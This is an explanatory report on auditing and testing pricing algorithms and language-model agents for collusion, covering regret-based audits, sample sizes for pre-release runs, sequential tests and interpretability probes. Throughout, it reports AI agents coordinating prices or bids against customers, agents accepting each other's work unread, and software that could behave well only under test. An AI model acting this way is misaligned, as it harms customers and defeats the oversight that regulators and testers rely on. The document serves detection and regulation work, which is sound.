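The same schedule would have produced different results in other markets. In Perth, the transition was still under way after 24 months. On Amazon, a regulator that stopped watching before sellers began to use resetting rules would have concluded that the software lowered prices. Where prices are high because one seller updates faster than another, they could be as high after three months as after 24. The regulator would then see no increase unless it had prices from before the faster software arrived or a separate estimate of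 the competitive price.

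## Statistical audits of a seller's price records

A regulator who uses margins to detect collusion has to estimate what they would have been under competition, which in the German petrol market took years of data from thousands of stations. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that needs only one seller's records. The test estimates how much more the seller could have earned at other prices, given what its rivals charged at the time, and the seller fails if it keeps passing up such profits.

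Hartline and colleagues prefer auditing a seller's price records to inspecting or testing its software. Reading source code takes experts, can expose trade secrets and reveals little about how a neural network will behave. Tests with simulated inputs cover only a small part of the conditions a program will face in the market, and a firm could design software that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions. Records also cover the whole deployment, which matters for coordination that appears late.

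### Two kinds of regret

Regret is the extra profit per period that a seller would have earned under a different rule if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. In a ten-period example, the two-price market gains a third price, €1.50, and the rival always charges €3. In seven busy periods, customers behave as before, and 13 would buy at €1.50. In three quiet periods, nobody will pay more than €1.50, and 12 customers buy at that price. The seller can tell the periods apart and charges €3 in busy ones and €1.50 in quiet ones.

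| Price charged | Periods | Profit earned | Profit at €1.50 | Profit at €2 | Profit at €3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3 | 7 | €70 | €45.50 | €84 | €70 |
| €1.50 | 3 | €18 | €18 | €0 | €0 |
| Total | 10 | €88 | €63.50 | €84 | €70 |

External regret compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price. Here that price is €2, which would have earned €4 less than the seller did, so the external regret is −€0.40 a period. Calibrated regret, or swap regret, allows a separate replacement for each price. Replacing every €3 with €2 and keeping €1.50 would have earned 84 + 18 = €102, so the calibrated regret is (102 − 88) / 10 = €1.40 a period. In general,

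calibrated regret = the highest average of [profit at σ(price charged) − profit at price charged]

where σ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each price. It is never negative, because σ may leave every price unchanged.

External regret misses the high price because the seller gains more from knowing which periods are quiet than it loses by not undercutting. Hartline and colleagues use a similar example to argue for calibrated regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that external regret can miss high prices even when the seller has no such knowledge. In the paper's example, one seller leads a rival that uses a common type of learning algorithm into high prices for a fixed share of all periods. Both sellers earn more than in any competitive equilibrium, yet each seller's external regret approaches zero.

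### Why low calibrated regret counts as competition

Hartline and colleagues call a seller non-collusive if its calibrated regret approaches zero as the record grows. Such a seller is charging close to the best price it can against its rivals' actual prices. Some algorithms guarantee that a seller meets this standard whatever its rivals do. The standard also lets sellers use what they know. For example, hotels in a business district may all charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher.

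If every seller meets the standard, prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game. In such an equilibrium, prices may be linked across sellers, but no seller would gain by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. In the two-price market, the only correlated equilibrium is for both sellers to charge €2.

A seller can fail the test without colluding in the narrow sense. If two sellers both stay at €3, each has a regret of €2 a period, whether the threat of retaliation keeps it there or it has never tried €2. This is because the calculation holds the rival's prices fixed and so ignores any punishment for undercutting. A seller that is bad at setting prices can also fail. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good algorithms are readily available. A failed audit therefore does not show what sustains a high price.

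A pass applies only to what the seller did in one deployment. A program that chooses at random at the start whether to collude passes when it chooses not to. An audit therefore cannot replace repeated runs before release.

### Records and unknown costs

For each period, the seller must record the price it charged, the quantity it sold and the probability its algorithm assigned to each price. The regulator does not need the code or the rivals' prices.

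The test uses the probabilities to estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge. Suppose a seller charges €2 with 5 percent probability and serves 12 customers when it does. The test counts 12 / 0.05 = 240 customers at €2 in the periods when the seller charges that price and none in the others. This gives the correct 12 on average, but a single period can change the estimate a lot, so it takes many periods for the errors to cancel out.

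This method requires the seller to try every price occasionally. Hartline and colleagues suggest adding some random prices to any algorithm that does not already do this. In the two-price market, trying €3 in one period in 20 against a rival at €2 costs a competitive seller 5 percent of its profit.

The regulator may not know the seller's costs either. It therefore sets a range of possible costs and uses the lowest regret within that range, which Hartline and colleagues call the plausible regret. If both sellers charge €3 and the cost is c, a seller that cut its price to €2 would earn 12 × (2 − c) instead of 5 × (3 − c), so the regret is 9 − 7c. At the true cost of €1, this is €2. If the regulator knows only that the cost is between €0.90 and €1.10, the plausible regret is €1.30. If the range extends to €1.30, the plausible regret is zero, and both sellers pass the audit while charging the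 monopoly price.

### How many periods the test needs

The regulator chooses a threshold r, and the seller passes if its estimated plausible regret plus a margin of error is at most 2r. With enough periods, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, and a seller whose plausible regret is 2r or more fails with at least that probability. Sellers in between may pass or fail. The following number of periods is enough:

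T = 8 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄ / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

(The theorem in the main text gives a quarter of this number. The proof needs a margin of error no larger than half the threshold, which multiplies the number by four.)

The table shows what each quantity means and how the formula applies to two markets. In both, r is half the regret of sellers at a typical high price, which is €3 in the two-price market and 1.78 in Calvano's market. At 1.78, the best price cut would gain a seller about 0.032 a period.

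| Quantity | Meaning | Two-price market | Calvano's market |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | Number of prices on the menu | 2 | 15 |
| p̄ | Highest price, with the largest possible demand counted as 1 | 3 | 1.97 |
| r | Threshold, in the same units | 0.083 (€1 for 12 customers) | 0.016 |
| π | Lowest probability of any price in any period | 5% | 1% |
| α | Permitted probability of error | 5% | 5% |
| T | Periods that are enough | 93 million | 2.5 trillion |

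A seller that sets one price a minute would take 177 years to produce 93 million periods of data, and one that sets a price every second would take about 80,000 years to produce 2.5 trillion. The formula would give 64 billion periods even if a seller in Calvano's market chose every price at random.

Reducing the permitted error from 5 to 1 percent increases T by only 18 percent in Calvano's market. Halving the threshold quadruples T, and halving the exploration rate nearly quadruples it. Random prices themselves cause regret, so a lower threshold can force a seller to explore less. If halving the threshold forces the seller to explore half as often, T grows almost sixteenfold.

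The formula is very conservative because it allows for any change in demand, even one chosen by an adversary. Auditing a real market may take far less data. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the data requirement is large and consider the test more suitable for online markets with very frequent transactions.

### The 2025 refinement

The original test cannot pass a seller that never uses some price, even for a harmless reason such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. The 2025 version makes the worst-case assumption that demand at each unused price would have been as high as the record allows. Demand does not rise with price, so an unused price can attract at most as many customers as the next lower price in use. If the seller uses no lower price, the test uses the largest possible demand. Regret calculated this way is called the pessimistic calibrated regret, and π now covers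 only the prices in use.

Sellers still have to try different prices to pass this version of the test. Suppose two sellers always charge €2 and serve six customers each. Because neither has tried €3, the test must allow for the possibility that all six customers would have paid it, giving each seller a profit of €12 instead of €6. The sellers therefore have a pessimistic regret of €6 a period and fail, even though they are fully competitive. Language-model sellers that settle on one price, as many did in Lee's experiment, would have the same problem.

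Hartline and colleagues tested the new version on Q-learners without memory that explored in 1 percent of periods. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 chose from 19 prices for a million periods in each of 100 runs. In most runs, prices settled at 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, twice the example threshold of 0.006, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. A regulator who could not rule out the higher cost would have passed a seller whose price was 20 percent above the competitive level.

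Longer runs did not solve this problem. Regret persisted at the true cost but faded at a wrongly assumed cost of 0.25, apart from losses due to exploration. Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the market before relying on the test.

The experiment also shows how small the regret can be when prices are clearly too high. Under the paper's demand model, the first seller's best price cut from 0.60 would raise its profit only from 0.169 to 0.176 a period. In a single run of a million periods, each rarely used price came up only about 500 times, so its estimated profit has a standard error of around 0.008, about as large as the gain. Reducing that error to a tenth would take 100 million periods.

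The full guarantee would require about ten quadrillion periods. For a million periods, the formal margin of error is about 150, although no seller in this market could earn even 1 per period. Every seller would fail if the comparison with the threshold included this margin, so the reported comparison must have left it out. The experiment is good evidence that uncertain costs can hide high prices, but it does not show that the complete test works with a million periods of data.

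### Late collusion in a long record

Both versions of the test average over the whole record, so a long competitive phase can hide later collusion. If a seller's regret is zero for 900,000 periods and 0.1 a period for the next 100,000, its average is 0.01. If sellers fail at an average of 0.02, and we ignore estimation error, this seller would fail only after colluding for 225,000 periods. After nine million competitive periods, it could collude for 2.25 million before failing.

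Averaging can hide even more when the market changes. Suppose a seller in the two-price market has no rival for 900,000 periods and charges €3, since charging €2 would earn €8 less per period. A rival then enters, and both charge €3, although the seller could now earn €2 more per period by undercutting. Calibrated regret is calculated by replacing every €3 in the seller's record with €2, including those from before the rival entered. The €8 losses in those early periods offset the later €2 gains, so the seller's regret stays at zero for 3.6 million periods after the rival enters.

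A regulator could instead test only recent periods. In the first example, regret over the last 100,000 periods is the full 0.1, so the regulator can set the threshold ten times higher than a test of the whole record would need. By the formula, this cuts the required data by a factor of 100, while the window still contains a tenth of the whole record.

Testing many windows creates more chances for a false alarm. Correcting for this requires longer windows, but the required length grows much more slowly than the number of windows. With Calvano's 15 prices, dividing the permitted error among ten separate windows increases the required length of each by 25 percent. Dividing it among all 900,001 overlapping windows of 100,000 periods in a million-period record would increase the required length by 150 percent.

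The length of the window is a much greater obstacle. Each window must contain enough data for its own test, which by the formula is 93 million periods even in the two-price market. The test may still miss collusion that fills only a small part of such a window. Honest sellers can also fail the test when windows are short, because a learning algorithm may have high regret for a while after costs or demand change.

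Hartline and colleagues leave open how to audit continuously without fixing the length of the record in advance. For now, a regulator could treat rising regret in recent periods as a reason to investigate, because an investigation requires less certainty than a penalty.

A regulator with access to the sellers' software could audit it without waiting for years of sales data. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose querying frozen copies of the sellers' pricing policies to map which prices follow each combination of past prices. Among Q-learners, extra profits correlated strongly with how many routes in these maps pass through a single combination and with how many combinations lead directly to the one where prices settle. The paper is a preliminary draft that tests only Q-learning, and a frozen copy cannot show what a seller will learn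 next. But an auditor could repeat the check every month, which would reveal a new strategy.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) argues that high prices can arise without either threats or a failure to optimise. In its model, one seller commits to a learning algorithm with low regret. The second seller can then choose its prices with fixed probabilities and never react to anything. If these probabilities earn it at least as much as random pricing would, prices end up far above the competitive level. The paper proves only that prices reach a small fraction of the monopoly price, but in its numerical results the fraction is 0.74 or more.

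For example, suppose the product costs nothing to make, and one customer buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to €1. The second seller charges €1 in 37 percent of periods and lower prices otherwise. It chooses these prices at random so that, for any amount p between €0.37 and €1, its price exceeds p with probability 0.37/p. The first seller then earns about €0.37 on average at any price in this range, because a higher price sells proportionally less often. A slight adjustment to the probabilities makes a price just below €1 the first seller's best choice, and its algorithm learns to charge that price. The second seller is cheaper in the other 63 percent of periods and also earns about €0.37 on average. The customer pays €0.74 on average, although the competitive price is almost zero.

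Hartline and colleagues reply that the audit would catch the second seller. In the example, the second seller could win the customer in every period by charging slightly less than the first, so its regret is about €0.63 a period. It avoids undercutting because the first seller's algorithm would lower its own price in response, but this does not excuse it under the audit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also stress that both sellers need low calibrated regret for prices to become competitive.

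The reply is convincing if the audit covers every seller. A rule that covered only learning software would miss the second seller, and the first would pass while its customers paid close to the monopoly price. One seller passing the audit is therefore weak evidence that a market is competitive.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes coordination that might go undetected even if the regulator audits everyone. AI agents bid in auctions that the highest bid wins. Each agent's bids look normal by themselves, but the agents bid high and low at the same times. If two agents each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3 when they bid independently and 1/2 when their bids always match, so the auctioneer loses a quarter of its revenue.

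The matching bids cause regret, but honest bidders also have regret if their bids vary for no good reason. In simulations, the coordinated bidders' regret was no higher, so they would also pass any threshold that the honest bidders pass. Xu and colleagues conjecture that this holds in general, but it depends on how much of the honest bidders' variation is a mistake. Comparing agents with one another revealed the coordination in simulations, but in real auction data, honest bidders' bids were already so closely correlated that moderate coordination would not have stood out.

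### What the authorities require

US courts do not treat high prices as illegal if competitors reach them without an agreement. Recent measures have therefore focused on pricing software and the information that competitors share. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting in 2024. That year, the Justice Department also sued RealPage, alleging that its pricing software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents.

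In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) discuss 2025 laws in California and New York and a US Senate bill from the same year. They say these measures restrict pricing algorithms or the channels through which algorithms communicate. None requires a seller to pass a regret audit.

Hartline and colleagues argue that a ban on all implicit exchange of information would be counterproductive. They prove that in some games, a learner with no calibrated regret cannot avoid generating useful information and profiting from it when it plays against a common type of learning algorithm. They built these games as worst cases, so the proof counts against a blanket ban more than against narrower rules on sharing confidential data.

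*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends that regulators require vanishing calibrated regret. It suggests statistical tests on deployment data as a possible alternative, with legal protection for algorithms that pass. Permanent protection would be risky where coordination appears late, because a seller could pass the tests while its prices were still competitive and keep the protection after they rose. Regulators could reduce this risk by letting the protection expire unless the seller passes again on recent data.

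## How long to test and how many runs to make

Before release, a tester has to rely on simulated runs, because there are no sales records to audit until a seller is on the market. The tester must choose how long each run lasts and how many to make. Runs that are too short miss coordination that takes time to form, and too few runs miss coordination that forms only some of the time. Adding runs does not always make up for shortening them, or vice versa.

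### What a clean set of runs proves

Suppose coordination appears within the evaluation horizon in a share p of all runs. The chance that n independent runs all stay clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5 percent, a tester who has seen n clean runs can reject that value of p with 95 percent confidence. The largest value left is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of ten runs shows coordination, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of runs in which it could appear is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent. For larger numbers of runs, n, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

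| Clean runs | Upper bound (95% confidence) | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same figure of 299 clean trials for a harm rate of 1 percent. Showing that a new version is safer than the old one takes more trials. By Kaur's formula, it takes 458 clean trials to increase tenfold the odds that the rate is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent.

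Engineers use the same kind of calculation to show that equipment is reliable. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. Reaching that level from independent runs alone takes 22 runs without a failure, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1, so the smaller figure must rely on other assumptions or earlier data.

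The same paper notes that developers may already have tuned a system to pass. A seller that colludes in 10 percent of runs passes a ten-run test 35 percent of the time. If a firm submits three such versions, at least one passes 72 percent of the time. A tester should therefore count every version submitted and divide the permitted error among them.

### Ten seeds in practice

Current studies of language-model agents often use about ten runs per condition. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents shared tasks, such as dividing up software tickets, and opened a private channel between two of the agents without hinting that they should collude. They define collusion as some agents coordinating at the expense of the team's goal, which is broader than the definition used here. They tested 19 models on ten seeds each, with and without the channel. A seed fixes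 the random choices in a run, such as the task and the order in which agents speak.

Nakamura and colleagues ran each model twice on each of ten seeds. A model that showed no collusion in these runs could still collude in up to 26 percent of cases if each seed counts as one observation, or up to 14 percent if all twenty runs are independent. The two runs on each seed share the same task, so the true bound lies between these figures.

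The researchers looked for changes in averages rather than counting collusive runs. Across all the models, the private channel raised a judging model's score for collusive language by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.35 to 0.71). The channel had no detectable effect on how well the pair did compared with the rest of the team. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but if the channel made no difference, there would still be about a one in three chance of a rise in at least 11.

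Ten seeds are also too few to judge a single model. Nakamura and colleagues extended the test of GPT-4.1-mini to 50 seeds and found that the channel did increase the pair's advantage, by 0.29 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 5 percent level, a tester needs about

(1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.29² = 74 seeds

With ten seeds, the chance is only about one in five. The researchers picked this model because its first results looked bad, and they rightly call the finding exploratory. A stricter check would leave out the ten seeds that led them to choose it.

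In all these tasks, each team completed only one round of planning and action, so even 299 clean runs would provide no evidence about coordination that builds up over months.

### Adding time

Suppose coordination has the same small chance of starting in every period, and takes m periods on average to appear. The chance that a run of T periods stays clean is about e^(−T/m), and for n such runs it is e^(−nT/m). This falls to 5 percent when

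n × T = 3 × m

Only the total running time matters here. If m is a million periods, the tester needs three million in total, and 30 runs of 100,000 periods are as good as three runs of a million. If three million periods pass without coordination, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that m is at least a million.

Many learning agents don't work like this. Their coordination needs a minimum amount of experience, so it cannot start before some period D. If it then takes m more periods on average, the chance of seeing it in at least one run is

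1 − e^(−n(T − D)/m) for T greater than D, and zero otherwise

The table divides three million periods in different ways. In the first column of results, coordination has a constant chance of starting and takes 750,000 periods on average to start. In the next column, the average is the same, but coordination never starts in the first 500,000 periods. In the last column, only half of all runs can ever lead to coordination, because early chance events lock the other half into competition.

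| Design | Constant chance | Minimum of 500,000 periods | Same minimum, half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 runs of 100,000 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 runs of 500,000 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 runs of 750,000 | 98% | 98% | 78% |
| 3 runs of 1,000,000 | 98% | 99.8% | 82% |
| 1 run of 3,000,000 | 98% | over 99.9% | 50% |

Coordination that needs 500,000 periods of learning cannot appear in shorter runs, however many a tester makes. Once each run is long enough, a tester should use the rest of the budget to make more runs rather than to extend one run.

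The tester doesn't know D in advance. For a table-based learner, the tester can at least estimate how long the agent takes to fill its table. Frick, for example, estimated 67,500 periods for 20 updates of every cell. A language model has no such table. The safest choice for any agent is to make each run as long as the agent will stay on the market before its next review. If that costs too much, the firm can approve the agent only for the number of periods tested.

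### When some runs end early

Some runs stop before coordination appears, because a computer crashes or the budget runs out. Statisticians call these runs censored. Their onset time is unknown, but coordination had not started by the time they stopped.

Suppose a tester starts ten runs, each with a limit of a million periods. Coordination appears in four of them, after 200,000, 350,000, 500,000 and 800,000 periods. Three others crash after 300,000, 400,000 and 600,000 periods, and the last three reach the limit without any coordination.

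The average of the four onset times is 462,500 periods, which is too low because it leaves out all the runs in which coordination would have taken longer. The Kaplan-Meier method, which comes from medical research, uses the censored runs for as long as they lasted. At each onset, it multiplies the share of runs still clean by

1 − onsets / runs still being observed

| Period | Runs still being observed | Onsets | Estimated share still clean |
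|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 350,000 | 8 | 1 | 0.90 × 7/8 = 0.79 |
| 500,000 | 6 | 1 | 0.79 × 5/6 = 0.66 |
| 800,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.66 × 3/4 = 0.49 |

An estimated 51 percent of runs would have coordinated by a million periods, compared with 40 percent if the tester divided the four coordinated runs by all ten. With only ten runs, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to 88 percent for the 51 percent estimate.

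If the chance of onset is constant, a simpler estimate is the total length of the runs divided by the number of onsets. The ten runs lasted 6.15 million periods in all and produced four onsets, so m is about 1.5 million periods. The Kaplan-Meier curve ends with the longest run, but this estimate also allows predictions for later periods, which are reliable only if the chance stays constant.

Both methods assume that runs end early for reasons unrelated to coordination. A tester who stops runs when prices look stable breaks this assumption, a mistake that Lee avoided. But if the agents have stopped exploring and learning and the market isn't changing, a competitive price that has settled will last, so the tester should count the run as clean until the horizon.

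### Agents and time windows that are not independent

A simulation with many agents seems to provide a large sample at once. But agents that share a market or a message board influence each other. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' behaviour, n agents carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose each agent in a large run has a 20 percent chance of joining an attack. A correlation of 0.1 means that if one agent joins, the chance that another joins rises from 20 to 28 percent. That sounds minor, yet 1,200 such agents carry the information of 1,200 / 120.9, or about ten, independent agents. Adding more hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also ten.

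If none of the 1,200 agents did anything harmful, the rule of three would suggest a harm rate of at most 0.25 percent, assuming the agents were independent. If correlation between them left the equivalent of only about ten independent observations, the bound would be roughly 26 percent. A correlation (ρ) of 0.01 would leave the equivalent of 92 independent agents, so estimating ρ from several separate runs can be more useful than adding agents to one run.

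Time windows within one run are also correlated, because a high price this week makes a high price next week more likely. If neighbouring windows have a correlation of φ, and the correlation is multiplied by φ with each further step, the n windows in a long record provide about as much information as n × (1 − φ) / (1 + φ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.8, 100 weekly windows provide about as much information as 11 independent ones.

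### Deciding as the evidence comes in

A tester can sometimes decide when to stop as the observations come in, instead of fixing their number in advance. Suppose that in a competitive market 10 percent of time windows look suspicious by chance, and that coordination raises this to 30 percent. In Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed in the 1940s, the tester starts with a score of 1. A suspicious window multiplies the score by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and a normal one multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78. At error rates of 5 percent, the tester reports coordination when the score reaches about 20 and stops without an alarm when it falls to about 0.05.

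Three suspicious windows in a row bring the score to 27, and twelve normal ones bring it down to 0.049. To estimate the average length of the test, one can use logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. If the true rate is 30 percent, the logarithm of the score rises on average by

0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln 0.78 = 0.154 per window

and the test takes about 17 independent windows. If the true rate is 10 percent, it takes about 23. These figures ignore the overshoot when the score jumps past its limit, so the real averages are slightly higher. A test with a fixed number of windows would need about 40 for the same error rates.

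The lower limit can end a test before late coordination starts. If prices stay competitive for the first 23 windows, the test will probably have stopped by then. Without the lower limit, the test continues but detects late coordination slowly. After 50 competitive windows, the score is typically around 0.003, and once coordination starts, it takes about 57 more windows to reach 20. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method known as CUSUM, cuts this delay to about 20 windows. But frequent resets create more opportunities for a false alarm, so a long test needs an upper limit well above 20.

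*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequential test for language-model agents. It uses probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to score how strongly a group of agents seems to be colluding. The tester converts each new score into a factor that averages at most 1 when nobody colludes, and multiplies these factors together. Without collusion, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 0.05, however often the tester checks it.

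Rose and colleagues only propose this and leave implementing and testing it to future work. Their results for single observations show why it would help. On the harder part of their benchmark, the best method for one model caught 38 percent of collusive runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of honest ones. Five independent observations at those rates would raise the chance of at least one correct alarm to 91 percent and the chance of at least one false alarm to 4.9 percent.

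According to the paper, the test is also guaranteed to miss at most 5 percent of collusion at these settings, but only if the scores rise when agents collude. In a separate set of runs, agents came to accept each other's work without reading it, though nobody had told them to collude. Three of the five scoring methods did no better than chance on those runs. With a score like that, the product tends to fall to 0.05 whether or not the agents collude, so the test would miss nearly all collusion.

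*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that nobody has yet thought to look for. A classic way to estimate the chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If four kinds have appeared once each in 200 sessions, the estimate is 2 percent. The paper constructs an upper bound on this chance, which remains valid even if the tester checks the bound after every session and stops as soon as it is low enough.

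Their method needs independent test sessions that resemble real use, though they extend it to cases where the two differ in known ways. They prove that the chance of a new failure can only fall as testing continues. This is true of a system that behaves the same way in session 1,000 as in session 1, but an agent that keeps learning after release can develop failures it was not capable of before. To apply the method to late coordination, a tester would have to count a whole run, from a fresh start to the horizon, as one session.

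### Faster simulation

A simulation can compress years of pricing into hours, and for simple algorithms it is the best way to save time. Each run of Calvano's Q-learners takes seconds to compute, so a tester can easily make 299 runs of 850,000 periods. Language-model agents are slower, and at two seconds per decision, a single run of that length takes about 20 days.

The simulation has to run faster than real time without changing how the agents learn or interact. As den Boer and colleagues showed, making exploration fade sooner can remove the collusion that the tester is looking for. The timing of price changes also matters. In most simulations all sellers change their prices at the same moment, but *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) has each seller update at its own random times and varies the chance that the rival updates at the same time. Sellers without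 memory had more difficulty settling on high prices together when their updates did not coincide, but sellers that could react to the rival's current price colluded regardless of the timing. A simulator that updates all prices at once can therefore overstate the risk for one algorithm while being accurate for another.

### Starting from the suspect state

A tester can start the agents with a history or memory in which both have been charging the monopoly price, instead of waiting for high prices to form. Cahyono used this approach to study the habit of accepting unread work.

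The results are most useful when the high prices collapse. If they fall back within 1,000 periods in 29 out of 29 runs, then at most 10 percent of runs from that starting point would keep prices high for longer, however the agents got there. If the high prices last, the tester learns that they are stable but not how likely the agents are to reach them. The starting state also matters because two pairs of sellers can charge the same high price while following different strategies.

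### Forcing price changes

A test that safe and unsafe agents react to differently needs far fewer repetitions than passive observation. In an example by Kaur, a procedure provokes harmful behaviour in 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attempt to provoke harm multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent. But if the procedure succeeds equally often with safe and unsafe systems, its result provides no evidence about whether a system is safe.

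The forced price cut, the standard test for collusion between Q-learners, can mislead. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs in Calvano's market for two million periods and then froze their strategies. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs when they forced one seller to cut its price for one period, but it also fell in 960 pairs when they forced a seller to raise its price. In 914 pairs, every possible starting situation led to the same price or price cycle, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance.

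The cut itself was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, which would normally count as evidence that punishment deters undercutting. However, a seller looking for the most profitable deviation could cut by a different amount or keep cutting. Because the rival's strategy is frozen, each of the seller's prices leads from one of the 225 situations to a known next one. The most the seller can earn from situation s is therefore

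V(s) = highest value of [profit + 0.95 × V(next situation)]

over all 15 prices. Repeating this calculation until the values stop changing gives the exact answer. The best deviation raised profit by 17.5 percent on average, and in all but one pair at least one seller could have gained.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Calvano and colleagues, who found that both sellers played a best response to each other in about half of the runs and that mistakes reduced profit by 0.2 percent on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe those earlier figures as losses from a single step, while their own allow for a whole sequence of deviations. They also trained their sellers differently, restarting from random prices every 10,000 periods. They repeated the audit on only five pairs trained in the original way. Even if all five gave the same result, up to 45 percent of such pairs could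 behave differently.

The calculation is better than the single forced cut because it takes no extra running time and checks every deviation, but it works only for agents with a small number of possible situations. With a language-model agent, a tester can force price cuts and increases of several sizes, each for several periods, and compare the reactions with those of agents known to be competitive. Even if either method finds a profitable deviation, customers may still pay high prices, as they did in these simulations because the sellers never tried that deviation.

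Pairing the frozen sellers with partners from other runs removed 80 percent of the price increase. This test quickly shows how much coordination depends on a particular partner, but it cannot show whether the new pair would coordinate later, because learning is switched off.

### Extrapolating from smaller tests

A tester might also measure how long coordination takes to appear in small markets and extrapolate to the real one. Suppose it takes 2,000 periods when agents choose among three prices, 8,000 with five and 32,000 with seven. If the time quadruples with every two added prices, coordination will take 8.2 million periods with 15 prices. If the time instead grows as a power of the number of prices, a curve through the first and last measurements gives 10,600 periods for five prices, not far from the 8,000 observed, but only 390,000 for 15. It would be hard to tell from three noisy measurements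 which curve is right, yet their predictions for 15 prices differ by a factor of 21.

The random-walk estimates for memoryless sellers show that times can grow this steeply. Extrapolating from the early part of a run is similarly risky, as it was in the simulated towns where most violations came after the first week. Such estimates can help a tester plan how long the runs should be, but the tester still has to do the runs.

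### Watching agents for 100 steps

Practical guidance for companies is still far from these numbers. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security advice, has a guide to threats in multi-agent systems. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), which is the two researchers' own proposal and not part of OWASP's guide, suggests adding long simulations to test suites. It describes these as watching the agents interact "for 100 steps" to see if anything odd happens.

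One clean run of 100 steps is weak evidence that agents will not coordinate. The chance of coordination within 100 steps could still be as high as 95 percent. Even if coordination has a constant chance of starting at each step, the tester can conclude only that it takes at least 33 steps to start on average. Thirty clean runs would lower the upper bound for the first 100 steps to about 10 percent, but would not rule out coordination that takes longer to develop.

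A 100-step test would have caught the price floors that Anthropic's agents agreed on by round 3, and the high prices in Lee's Claude markets. But a tester waiting for matching prices would have missed the four language-model sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study whose prices took about 440 rounds to align. The proposal makes sense as a quick first check, especially since Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also recommend logging everything and continuing to monitor agents after release, but it is not a basis for approving an agent that will run for a year.

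### A test plan for a pricing agent

Suppose an online shop wants to release an agent that sets one price an hour, keeps learning, and comes up for review after a year. A complete plan could look like this.

| Choice | Plan |
|---|---|
| Length of each run | 8,760 periods, one year of hourly prices |
| Harmful outcome | Four weeks in a row with an average price more than a quarter of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price |
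| Rivals | A copy of the agent, a copy with a separate history, another vendor's agent, and a simple program that undercuts and then resets |
| Market | Changing demand and costs, one seller entering or leaving, random timing of price changes |
| Runs | 62 for each kind of rival, 248 in all |
| Rule for passing | At most one harmful run with each kind of rival |
| Conclusion if the agent passes | With 95% confidence, at most a 10% chance of harm within a year against each kind of rival |

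The harmful outcome is defined by prices because very high prices can hurt customers without earning the sellers much, as happened with Lee's GPT sellers. The definition also covers the whole run. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) distinguishes between judging an algorithm by its results while it learns and judging it by where it ends up. Customers pay during both phases, so the tester should also report the share of time that prices are above the competitive level, the measure that Meylahn and Schäfer recommend.

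The number of runs follows from the same reasoning as the upper bound for clean runs. Dividing the 5 percent error among four kinds of rival leaves 1.25 percent for each. If the true chance of harm were 10 percent, the probability of seeing no more than one harmful run in 62 would be

0.9⁶² + 62 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶¹ = 1.1 percent

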